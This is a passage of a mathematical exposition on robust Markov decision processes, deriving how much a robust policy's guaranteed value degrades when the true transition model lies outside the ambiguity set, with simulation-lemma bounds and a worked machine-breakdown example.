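# Performance of robust policies when the true model lies outside the ambiguity set

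## Robust planning and how the truth can fall outside the set

A robust Markov decision process models sequential decisions when the planner knows only roughly how actions lead to outcomes. The planner specifies a set of models that might be true, rather than relying on a single estimate, and chooses the policy whose worst performance over that set is best. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace the idea to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, and its modern form to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, which extended the standard algorithm for decision processes to the worst-case problem. Applications listed by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, include medical decisions, hospital operations, production planning and energy systems.

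In return for caution, the planner gets a policy that will earn at least a minimum value, which can be computed in advance, if the true model is in the set. This guarantee does not cover models outside the set, and the true model can end up there in several ordinary ways. It therefore matters a great deal whether a small error in the set reduces the guaranteed value only slightly or can eliminate it.

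### States, actions and the worst case

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P$. For every state and action, the kernel gives a probability distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ over the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The planner knows the rewards and is uncertain only about the kernel, so "model" below means the kernel.

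A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Its discounted value from state $s$ under kernel $P$ is

$$V^\pi_P(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can be worth more than this number. There is a second way to read it, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets as an exercise: $1-\gamma$ acts like a probability of the whole process ending at each step, with nothing earned afterwards. At $\gamma=0.99$ the process then lasts 100 steps on average.

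The planner's single best estimate of the kernel is the nominal model $\hat P$. Around it the planner draws an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, which much of the literature calls an uncertainty set. The robust value of a policy is its lowest value over the set,

$$\underline V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^\pi_P(s),$$

and the robust policy $\pi_R$ is the one with the highest robust value.

Most of the theory assumes that the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. This means that $\mathcal P$ is a product of separate sets $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, one for each state and action, so that an imagined adversary can pick the worst distribution for each pair without regard to the choices made elsewhere. The assumption buys tractability. For general sets, Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody expects an efficient general method.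 With rectangularity, the robust value of the best policy satisfies a one-step equation,

$$\underline V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\underline V(s')\Big\},$$

and the planner can solve it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The resulting policy needs no memory and no randomization.

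Ou and Bi remark that rectangularity often fails in real problems. For instance, one worn part may raise the failure rate in several states together, but an adversary who picks each rate separately can choose combinations that never occur. This makes the robust value lower than it needs to be. The true kernel still belongs to the product set, even with linked errors, as long as each of its rows belongs to its own $\mathcal P_{s,a}$.

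### A machine with two modes

In a small example, a factory has one machine, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. In "safe" mode the machine earns 0.9 a step and never breaks down. In "run" mode it earns 1 a step, but after each step it breaks down with probability $b$. After a breakdown, the machine earns nothing for one step and then works again. The nominal model has $b=0$, and the ambiguity set allows any $b$ from 0 to 0.05.

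Safe mode is worth $0.9/(1-0.99)=90$. For run mode, write $v$ for the value of a working machine. A broken machine earns nothing for one step and then works, so it is worth $0.99v$. Hence

$$v=1+0.99\,\big[(1-b)\,v+b\cdot 0.99\,v\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{1}{0.01+0.0099\,b}.$$

At the nominal $b=0$ this gives 100. The value falls as $b$ rises, so the worst model in the set is $b=0.05$, which gives run mode a robust value of 95.28. This exceeds safe mode's 90, so the robust policy chooses run mode. Safe mode would become the robust choice only if the set included breakdown probabilities above about 0.11.

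### The guarantee for a truth inside the set

Let $P^\circ$ be the true kernel. A minimum over a set is never larger than the value at any one member of the set, so if $P^\circ\in\mathcal P$, then

$$V^{\pi_R}_{P^\circ}(s)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}V^{\pi_R}_P(s)\ =\ \underline V^{\pi_R}(s).$$

The argument requires only that the true model belong to the ambiguity set, not rectangularity or any measure of distance. If the machine's true breakdown probability is 0.02, running earns 98.06, above the guaranteed 95.28.

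A planner who optimizes against the nominal model alone has no such guarantee. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, constructs a small problem in which the planner estimates the probabilities from samples and treats the estimate as exact. The resulting policy does at least as well as its computed value with probability exactly one half for every odd sample size, and that probability does not exceed 75 per cent for any sample size.

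Membership is sufficient for the guarantee, but it is not necessary. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove it from a weaker condition, namely that for every state $s$ and the action $a$ the policy takes there,

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\underline V^{\pi}(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}P^\circ(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V^{\pi}(s').$$

When the planner scores next states by their robust values, the worst distribution in the set must score no higher than the true one. Let $T$ be the operation that takes a guess at the state values and returns one step of reward plus the discounted expected guess for the next state, under the true kernel. The condition is then $\underline V^\pi\le T\,\underline V^\pi$. Applying $T$ again preserves the inequality, so $\underline V^\pi\le T\,\underline V^\pi\le T^2\,\underline V^\pi\le\dots$. This sequence converges to the policy's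 true value, which is therefore at least $\underline V^\pi$.

So a true model outside the set does harm only when it is worse, for the policy in use, than every model in the set. If the planner had allowed only breakdown probabilities between 0.01 and 0.05, a machine that never breaks would be outside the set and would earn 100. Petrik and Russell use this fact deliberately. Their algorithm keeps a short list of candidate value functions and builds sets just large enough to give a valid lower bound for those candidates. It adds to the list until the bound also holds for the robust solution. The resulting sets can be much smaller than sets that must contain the true model.

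### How the truth ends up outside

The most orderly way is statistical. Planners often build the set from data, as a confidence region around the observed frequencies. In the standard recipe that Petrik and Russell describe, a state-action pair with $n$ recorded transitions gets every distribution whose summed absolute difference from those frequencies is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

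where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the failure probability that the planner accepts. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over possible datasets, the robust value is then a true lower bound for every policy at once. Grand-Clément puts the general principle in one line: the robust policy attains its robust value with a probability at least as large as the probability that the set contains the truth. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) carries the same guarantee over to problems whose states consist of several separately modelled variables.

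The region can fail to contain the true model with probability up to $\delta$. For three states, two actions and $\delta=0.05$, a radius of 0.1 requires about 1,370 transitions from each state-action pair. With a hundred states, it requires about 15,500. In misses of this kind, the true model is nearly always only slightly outside the region. In the three-state case, the inequality behind the recipe implies that the chance of any true distribution being more than twice the radius from the observed frequencies is below one in ten billion.

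That comfort depends on the samples coming from the true system, but often they come from a simulator. Ramani analyses a planner who must sample a proxy because the real process cannot be sampled. The bound on the loss has two parts. One shrinks as the sample grows and the planner tightens the set. The other measures the mismatch between proxy and reality, and does not shrink however many samples the planner draws. More data can therefore push the true model out of the set. Suppose the simulator's distribution for one pair differs from the true one by 0.04 in summed absolute difference. In the three-state case the confidence radius drops below 0.04 at about 8,600 samples per pair, and from then on the set shrinks around the simulator's distribution and excludes the true one.

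Simulators can go wrong through drift, a change in the real system after calibration. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, using the example of a retailer who computes each store's orders from a demand model that fits past sales. If demand then rises, a store that keeps its old orders sells out, and the retailer doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. Recalibrating on data from the policy in use can therefore miss the change that matters. Engineers who train robots in simulation try to account for differences between the simulator and the real system by varying friction, mass and latency over a range. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of that field, warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee success in untested environments.

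Parikh and colleagues also treat a more awkward case, in which the simulator averages out a hidden variable that drives the real system. What happens next can then depend on the past as well as on the current modelled state, and no kernel over the modelled states is exactly right. The distance between the truth and the set is defined only if a true kernel exists, so a planner here first has to enlarge the list of states.

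A set can also have the wrong shape, allowing large deviations in some directions but only small ones in others. Ho and colleagues study sets that place a single budget on the sum of the deviations across all actions in a state. This is less pessimistic than taking the worst case for each action separately, and they prefer it because it typically yields better policies when the set is built from data. But if the budget is 0.1 and a state has five actions, the set excludes a true model that deviates by 0.03 at every action, because the total is 0.15. The same set would allow a deviation more than three times as large at one action if the other actions had none.

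The last cause is a missing transition. The support of a kernel at a given state and action is the list of next states with positive probability, and the true support may include a state that every model in the set rules out. For example, a transition with probability 0.001 has about a one-in-four chance of never appearing in 1,370 observations. If it doesn't appear, a planner who confines the set to observed transitions will leave it out, and a set built on Kullback–Leibler divergence around the observed frequencies will exclude it at any radius. Data collection makes such omissions more likely, because a sensible operator avoids dangerous states. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reproduces this situation in five simulated control tasks. The training data are deliberately sparse where the dynamics are most sensitive, but the evaluation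 includes all of those regions.

### How far outside

To say how much of the guarantee survives, one needs a measure of how far out the truth lies. The usual choice is total variation (TV), although alternatives such as Wasserstein distance also take account of how far apart the states are. For two distributions $p$ and $p'$ over next states,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,p')=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-p'(s')|.$$

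The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, which is the definition Chen and colleagues use. It runs from 0 to 1 and is half the summed absolute difference used in the confidence recipe, so a radius of 0.1 in that recipe is a radius of 0.05 in TV.

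The distance from the truth to the set is the smallest, over kernels in the set, of the largest TV gap at any state and action:

$$d(P^\circ,\mathcal P)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \max_{s,a}\ \mathrm{TV}\big(P^\circ(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

For a rectangular set, we can find the nearest member of $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ separately for each state-action pair and take the largest of the resulting gaps as the distance. If each $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is a full TV ball of radius $\sigma$ around the nominal distribution, and the true distribution lies $\rho>\sigma$ from that centre, the gap is exactly $\rho-\sigma$, because the nearest member lies on the straight line between the two distributions. Since the definition takes a maximum, a single badly wrong row determines the distance, even if the policy never visits that state.

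Suppose the machine can also fail in a way the planner did not think of. In addition to "working" and "broken", it has a third state, "wreck", which it never leaves and where it earns nothing. Every model in the planner's set gives zero probability to moving from either of the other two states to "wreck". In truth, each step in run mode wrecks the machine with probability $q$, causes an ordinary breakdown with probability $b$ of at most 0.05, and otherwise leaves the machine working. The member of the set with the same $b$ gives "working" a probability that is $q$ too high and "wreck" one that is $q$ too low, so its total variation distance from the truth is $q$. No other member is closer, because all of them give zero probability to an event whose true probability is $q$. The remaining rows agree, so the truth lies at distance $q$ from the set. The planner's figure for running stays at 95.28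 whatever $q$ is.

The true model lies outside the planner's set because of the set's shape as well as its size. A full TV ball of radius 0.05 around the nominal model, taken over all three states, would have contained the true model whenever $b+q\le 0.05$. The planner's set has the same radius but extends only towards ordinary breakdowns. Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes, so a machine that is never wrecked but breaks down with probability $0.05+q$ is also at distance $q$ from the set.

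## How much one policy's value can differ between two models

The distance from the truth to the ambiguity set measures a difference in probabilities. To translate it into a difference in value, we can run one policy $\pi$ in two kernels, $P$ and $P'$, that share their states, actions and rewards. Here $P$ can represent the truth and $P'$ the nearest model in the set. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and for every state and action the two next-state distributions are at most $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation. Bounds on the gap between $V^\pi_P$ and $V^\pi_{P'}$ are called "simulation lemmas" because they show how well one model can simulate another.

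Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm to explore an unknown environment and needed to know how often it must visit a state before its estimates there are good enough to plan with. Their lemma requires every transition probability to be accurate to within some $\alpha$ of order $(\eta/(NTG))^2$, where $\eta$ is the tolerated error in value, $N$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of steps considered and $G$ is the largest total reward over those steps.

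The proof first sets aside all transitions with probability below a threshold $\beta$, because a path of $T$ steps crosses one of them with probability at most $\beta NT$. On every other path, each step's probability is off by a factor of at most $1\pm\alpha/\beta$, and the probability of the whole path by at most that factor to the power $T$. Choosing $\beta=\sqrt\alpha$ balances the two errors. The resulting condition is strict. With three states, $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerated error of 10 out of 100, $\alpha$ can be at most a few billionths. This was acceptable to Kearns and Singh because they only needed the number of visits to grow polynomially.

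Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit a 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford with replacing the condition on each entry of the kernel with one on whole rows. That change leads to the bound in general use today.

### The one-step recursion

Write $V$ and $V'$ for the policy's values in the two models, and $P_s$ and $P'_s$ for the next-state distributions when the policy acts in state $s$. (If the policy randomizes, these are averages over its actions, and averaging cannot push them more than $\varepsilon$ apart.) Each value is one step of reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The reward is the same in both models, so it cancels, and adding and subtracting one term gives

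$$V(s)-V'(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P_s(s')-P'_s(s')\big)V(s')\;+\;\gamma\sum_{s'}P'_s(s')\big(V(s')-V'(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the error made in this step. At most $\varepsilon$ of probability moves, and moving it can change the value by at most the difference between the best and the worst state, which is no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is an average of the errors at the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest error over all states, $\Delta$. Hence

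$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted number of steps at which the models can differ, and the other is the largest loss in value that one such difference can cause.

Published versions of this bound differ by a factor of two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun bounds the first sum by the summed absolute difference between the rows, which is up to $2\varepsilon$, times the largest possible value. This doubles the final bound, but the doubling is avoidable. Because both rows sum to one, subtracting a constant from every value leaves the first sum unchanged, and subtracting the midpoint of their range halves the largest possible absolute value. The smaller version appears as a standard lemma in papers as recent as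 *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), which also allows for errors in the rewards. If each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon_R$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

The same textbook unrolls the recursion into an exact identity that weights each row's error by how often the policy visits the corresponding state. The bound above drops those weights and uses the worst error for every state.

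For the policy that always runs the machine, the linear bound is much larger than the actual difference in value. The nominal model has no breakdowns and the other model has a breakdown probability of 0.05, so their rows for run mode are 0.05 apart and the bound is 495. The policy is worth 100 in the first model and 95.28 in the second, a difference of 4.72. Most of the excess comes from the first sum. In the nominal model a working machine is worth 100 and a broken one 99, so each unit of probability that moves to the broken state lowers the value by 1, whereas the general bound assumes 100. With 1 in place of 100, the recursion gives 4.95.

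### Following the overlap

A bound of 495 is useless even to a planner who knows nothing about the values, because the difference cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr traced the problem to how the recursion adds up errors. It counts a further $\varepsilon$ of probability as misplaced at every step, forever, although the total probability is only 1. Their proof tracks the probability that has not yet been misplaced.

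Start both models in the same state, and let $\mu_t$ and $\mu'_t$ be the distributions over states after $t$ steps. Their overlap is

$$m_t=\sum_s\min\big(\mu_t(s),\mu'_t(s)\big),$$

the amount of probability that the two distributions place identically. It equals one minus their total variation distance, and at the start it is 1. In each state $s$, both models hold at least $\min(\mu_t(s),\mu'_t(s))$. Each model sends this shared amount onward according to its own row, and the two rows overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Therefore

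$$m_{t+1}\ \ge\ \sum_s\min\big(\mu_t(s),\mu'_t(s)\big)\sum_{s'}\min\big(P_s(s'),P'_s(s')\big)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,m_t .$$

Each step therefore keeps at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so $m_t\ge(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Probability mass that stops overlapping may overlap again later, which can only increase $m_t$.

The expected rewards at step $t$ can differ only through the probability outside the overlap. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most $1-m_t$, and so at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Discounting and summing over all steps gives

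$$\big|V(s)-V'(s)\big|\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\ =\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\ =:\ L(\varepsilon).$$

Lobel and Parr measure the transition error by the summed absolute difference, which is twice the total variation, so their formula has half their error term where $L$ has $\varepsilon$. Putting a total variation of 0.01 straight into their formula at $\gamma=0.99$ therefore gives 33.1 instead of the correct 49.75.

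The other detail is a slip in the overlap step. The last inequality should use the minimum row overlap over all states, since the shared probability could lie entirely in the state where the rows agree least. Both the preprint and the journal version of Lobel and Parr use the maximum instead, and with that the inequality can fail. This doesn't affect the result, because the next line uses only the fact that every row overlap is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

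### The two bounds compared

Replacing $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ in the sum with $t\varepsilon$ gives exactly the linear bound. The two expressions nearly agree when $t\varepsilon$ is small. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probability of having gone astray after 10 steps is at most 0.096 by the first expression and 0.10 by the second. After 200 steps, the first gives 0.87, while the second gives 2, which is too large to be a probability.

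At $\gamma=0.99$, where the largest possible value is 100, the bounds are as follows.

| TV distance $\varepsilon$ | Linear bound $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Tight bound $L(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.01 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.19 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.83 |

Rewriting $L$ makes the relation between the columns plain:

$$L(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{x}{1+x},\qquad x=\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

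The linear bound is the same expression without the denominator $1+x$. Here $x$ is the error per step, $\varepsilon$, times $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is the expected number of transitions if the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. When $x$ is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the two bounds have the same slope at zero, and Lobel and Parr recover the linear bound as the first-order expansion of their own. No line through the origin with a smaller slope could be a valid bound. At $x=1$, which means an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0101 when $\gamma=0.99$, the linear bound reaches the largest possible value and is no longer informative, while the tight bound is exactly half that value.

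The tight bound improves least on the linear one when errors are small, which is where a planner would most want an improvement. To keep the difference below 10 out of 100, the linear bound requires $\varepsilon\le0.00101$ and the tight one $\varepsilon\le0.00112$. The tight bound is more useful for larger errors, where it still gives a guarantee, though a weak one. It also depends heavily on the horizon. An error of 0.01 can reduce a policy's value by 8 per cent of the largest possible value at $\gamma=0.9$, 50 per cent at 0.99 and 91 per cent at 0.999.

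### A pair of models that attains the bound

The bound $L(\varepsilon)$ cannot be lowered, because Lobel and Parr give two models whose values differ by exactly that much. Both models have a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns nothing. In the first model, each state always returns to itself. The second is the same except that the good state moves to the bad one with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. Starting from the good state, the policy is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the first model and $1/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ in the second.

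The leak has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$, because it gives the process a second way to end. At $\gamma=0.99$, a leak of 0.01 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

In this example every inequality in the proof holds with equality. Probability that leaves the overlap never returns to it, and it moves from a state with the highest reward to one with the lowest. This happens with the machine's "wreck" state but not with an ordinary breakdown, though both can lie at the same distance from the planner's model. Any bound that uses only $\varepsilon$, $\gamma$ and the range of the rewards must therefore be large enough to cover the wreck, even if the real error is a breakdown. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats tightness as a reason to improve simulator training,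 since a sharper analysis of the value gap could add little.

The bound is also symmetric, so it limits both how much better and how much worse the policy can do in $P$ than in $P'$. If the planner's model contains the leak and the true model does not, the policy does better than the planner predicted.

### Planning in the wrong model

So far the policy has been fixed. A planner who optimizes in one model and acts in another faces a second kind of loss, the gap between what the chosen policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. Let $P^\circ$ be the truth, $\hat P$ the planner's model, $\pi^*$ the best policy for $P^\circ$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat P$. Then

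$$V^{\pi^*}_{P^\circ}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\circ}=\big(V^{\pi^*}_{P^\circ}-V^{\pi^*}_{\hat P}\big)+\big(V^{\pi^*}_{\hat P}-V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}\big)+\big(V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\circ}\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in $\hat P$. The other two brackets each compare one policy's value in two models, so each is at most $L(\varepsilon)$ and the loss is at most $2L(\varepsilon)$. The loss can come from a modeled value that is too low for the best policy, too high for the policy the planner picks, or both. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound $2L(\varepsilon)$ is 18.0 for an error of 0.001 and 99.5 for an error of 0.01.

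Mastin and Jaillet (2012), in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, had reached this result twelve years earlier by another route. They consider a planner who computes a policy in advance from estimated probabilities, stores it as a lookup table and then applies it to a system with different probabilities. The total variation error is at most $k$ at every state and action. Mastin and Jaillet step backwards from the end of the problem and track two errors. One is the difference between the best value in the true model and the best value in the estimated model. The other is the difference between what the stored policy is worth in the estimated model and what it earns in the true one. For rewards between 0 and 1, each satisfies

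$$f_t\ \le\ \gamma k\,V^{\max}_{t+1}+\gamma(1-k)\,f_{t+1},$$

where $f_t$ bounds the error at stage $t$ and $V^{\max}_{t+1}$ is the largest value possible from the next stage on. An adversary who wants to inflate the estimate can move probability $k$ from a worthless state to the best one. That leaves at most $1-k$ on which to carry forward the errors from later stages. The standard recursion lacks this factor $1-k$, and the whole difference between the linear and the tight bound comes from it. With an infinite horizon $V^{\max}$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for the fixed point gives

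$$f=\frac{\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-k))}=L(k).$$

Adding the two errors gives a loss of at most $2L(k)$. Lobel and Parr do not cite the earlier paper. They add the statement for an arbitrary policy, the treatment of reward errors and the two-state example.

The factor of two comes from adding two worst cases, so reaching it requires the model to underrate one policy and overrate another by the full amount at once. Mastin and Jaillet construct a problem in which this happens. The planner makes a single choice, between path A and path B. On path A, each step has probability $k$ of reaching a state that gives the maximum reward for all the remaining time, but the estimated model assigns that probability to a dead end. On path B, the true model has the dead ends and the estimated model has the maximum-reward states. Small rewards along path A make the two paths look equally good in the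 estimated model. In the true model, A is worth twice its estimate and B is worth nothing, so an arbitrarily small bonus for choosing B makes the planner lose everything that A offers.

Their worked example has no discounting, and they note that discounted ones follow the same pattern. At $\gamma=0.99$ one case is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the first step gives no reward, and after that, in the true model, A gives a reward of 1 at every step and B gives none. In the planner's model, each transition on A has probability 1/101 of leading to a dead end, and each transition on B has probability 1/101 of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 for ever. The planner values both at 49.5. If it chooses B, it loses 99, which is exactly $2L(1/101)$ and the most any policy could have earned, even though the error in each row of its model is under 1 per cent.

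Mastin and Jaillet point out that their analysis is strictly worst-case and that tight instances are unlikely in practice. The construction requires the two options to have errors in opposite directions, nearly equal estimated values, and permanent consequences.

### Finite horizons and undiscounted problems

Discounting plays no essential part in any of this. For a problem that pays up to 1 at each of $H$ steps, without discounting, summing $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$ over the steps bounds the difference in one policy's value by

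$$H-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

Lobel and Parr derive this bound in an appendix. Mastin and Jaillet's bound on the loss from planning in the wrong model is again exactly twice as large, and it also holds when the states, rewards and probabilities change from stage to stage. With $H=100$ and an error of 0.001, the loss is at most 9.6 out of 100. With an error of 0.01 it is at most 73.2, and Mastin and Jaillet's two-path problem attains that figure. Their problem can have at most $(1-k)/k$ stages after the first, because with more stages the payments along path A would exceed the largest allowed reward. For $k=0.01$ the limit is 99, exactly the number needed when $H=100$.

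For small errors the loss bound is close to $\varepsilon H(H-1)$, so it grows with the square of the horizon. Some published bounds have only one factor of $H$ because they scale rewards differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) scales rewards so that an episode's total reward is at most 1. With this scaling, the difference in one policy's value is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over complete trajectories. The difference is also at most the sum of the expected one-step distances, which is no more than $H\varepsilon$. Converting back to rewards of up to 1 per step multiplies the bound by $H$.

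Without a discount factor or a fixed end, something else has to limit how long errors can accumulate. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) covers problems in which the process runs until it reaches a goal and the planner minimizes the total cost of getting there. Its simulation lemma requires every step to have a positive cost, and the error bound scales inversely with the smallest one. A minimum cost limits the expected number of steps. For example, if each step costs at least 0.1 and a policy's expected total cost is 5, the policy takes at most 50 steps on average. As the minimum cost approaches zero, both this limit and the error bound grow to infinity.

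## What a robust policy still guarantees at a given distance from the set

To extend the two-model bound $L(\varepsilon)$ to a whole set of kernels, it is enough to apply it to the member nearest the true kernel.

### A floor under the promise

Suppose the true kernel $P^\circ$ lies at distance $\varepsilon$ from the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, and let $\bar P$ be the nearest member. No row of $\bar P$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from the matching row of the truth. So for any policy $\pi$ and any starting state,

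$$V^\pi_{P^\circ}(s)\ \ge\ V^\pi_{\bar P}(s)-L(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \underline V^\pi(s)-L(\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality is the two-model bound. The second is the ordinary guarantee for a model in the set, and the formula reduces to it when $\varepsilon=0$.

For the machine, the planner promises 95.28. The floor falls to 86.3 if the true model is at distance 0.001 from the set, about 45.5 ($95.28-49.75$) at 0.01, 12.1 at 0.05, and zero at about 0.2. Actual earnings depend on which outcome receives the extra probability. Running the machine earns 94.39 if the breakdown probability is 0.06, but 49.03 if the breakdown probability is 0.05 and there is a further 0.01 chance of a wreck. Both models are 0.01 from the set, so a floor that depends only on distance cannot exceed either value.

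The promised value and the distance alone do not guarantee a higher return than this. In one example, a state gives a reward of 0.906 per step, and the planner's set contains only one model, in which each step has probability 0.01 of leading to a state where the reward is 1 per step forever. In the true model, the same probability leads to a state where the reward is always 0. The promised value is again 95.28, but the policy's actual return is 45.5.

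### Choosing the nearest kernel row by row

If the ambiguity set is rectangular, the planner can choose $\bar P$ row by row, because combining one row from each $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ always gives a model in the set.

If the set links its rows, combining rows from different members may give a model outside the set. Suppose a worn part raises the breakdown probability equally in two states, so the set contains only pairs $(b,b)$ with $b$ between 0 and 0.05. If the true pair is $(0,\,0.05)$, each number is within its own range, but the nearest member is $(0.025,\,0.025)$, at a distance of 0.025. The floor still holds with $\varepsilon = 0.025$.

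The budget sets that Ho and colleagues study are an intermediate case. In the earlier example, with a budget of 0.1 (now in total variation) over five actions and a truth off by 0.03 at each, the nearest member is off by 0.02 at every action, so the distance is 0.01. The guarantee still holds in full for a policy that always takes the same action in that state, because the policy uses only one of the five rows and the set has a member that matches the truth on that row. A policy that randomizes evenly over the five actions can fall short of its guarantee, because its average row is off by up to 0.03 in the truth and by at most 0.02 in any member. This matters in practice because the best robust policy for a budget set may have to randomize.

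### Falling short of the promise and falling short of the best

The floor limits the *shortfall* (the promise minus what the policy earns) but not the *regret* (the loss relative to the best policy for the true model).

To bound the regret, let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the truth, and let $D$ be the distance from the truth to the farthest member of the set, again taking the largest row gap. The kernel that is worst for $\pi^*$ is at most $D$ from the truth, so

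$$V^{\pi^*}_{P^\circ}\ \le\ \underline V^{\pi^*}+L(D)\ \le\ \underline V^{\pi_R}+L(D)\ \le\ V^{\pi_R}_{P^\circ}+L(\varepsilon)+L(D).$$

The middle step holds because the robust policy $\pi_R$ has the highest robust value, and the last step follows from the floor. The regret is therefore at most $L(\varepsilon)+L(D)$. If the set contains a single model, $\varepsilon$ and $D$ are equal and the bound is $2L(\varepsilon)$, the same as for planning in the wrong model.

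The two distances depend differently on the size of the set. The table assumes that the true model is 0.01 from the nominal model, that the set is a full total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ around the nominal model, and that $\gamma=0.99$.

| Radius $\sigma$ | Nearest member | Farthest member, at most | Shortfall at most | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
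| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 33.1 | 92.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 66.4 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 74.8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 85.6 |

The shortfall bound reaches zero when the ball is just large enough to include the true model. The regret bound is lowest at that same radius and then rises, because enlarging the ball further adds models that are farther from the true one. Before that radius, the regret bound falls because $L$ is curved. When errors are so small that $L$ is nearly linear, the regret bound barely changes until the ball includes the true model.

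In the machine example, enlarging the ambiguity set can raise or lower actual regret. If the planner allows breakdown probabilities up to 0.15 instead of 0.05, the robust policy switches from running the machine to safe mode, with a promised value of 90. If the machine never breaks, safe mode earns exactly 90 but running would have earned 100, so the larger set causes a regret of 10 where the smaller set had none. If the true breakdown probability is instead 0.05 and running wrecks the machine with probability 0.01, a planner using the smaller set runs the machine and earns 49.03, about 41 less than safe mode would have earned. The larger set avoids this loss, even though none of its models includes a wreck.

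### How the promise moves when the set moves

The same argument shows how sensitive the promise is to the planner's choice of set. To compare two sets we need a distance between them. The Hausdorff distance between two sets $\mathcal U$ and $\mathcal W$ of distributions is

$$d_H(\mathcal U,\mathcal W)=\max\Big\{\sup_{u\in\mathcal U}\inf_{w\in\mathcal W}\mathrm{TV}(u,w),\ \ \sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\inf_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathrm{TV}(u,w)\Big\}.$$

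If the Hausdorff distance between two sets is $\eta$, every member of either set is within $\eta$ of some member of the other (or, for sets that are not closed, within any distance greater than $\eta$). For two rectangular ambiguity sets, we use the largest Hausdorff distance over all state-action pairs.

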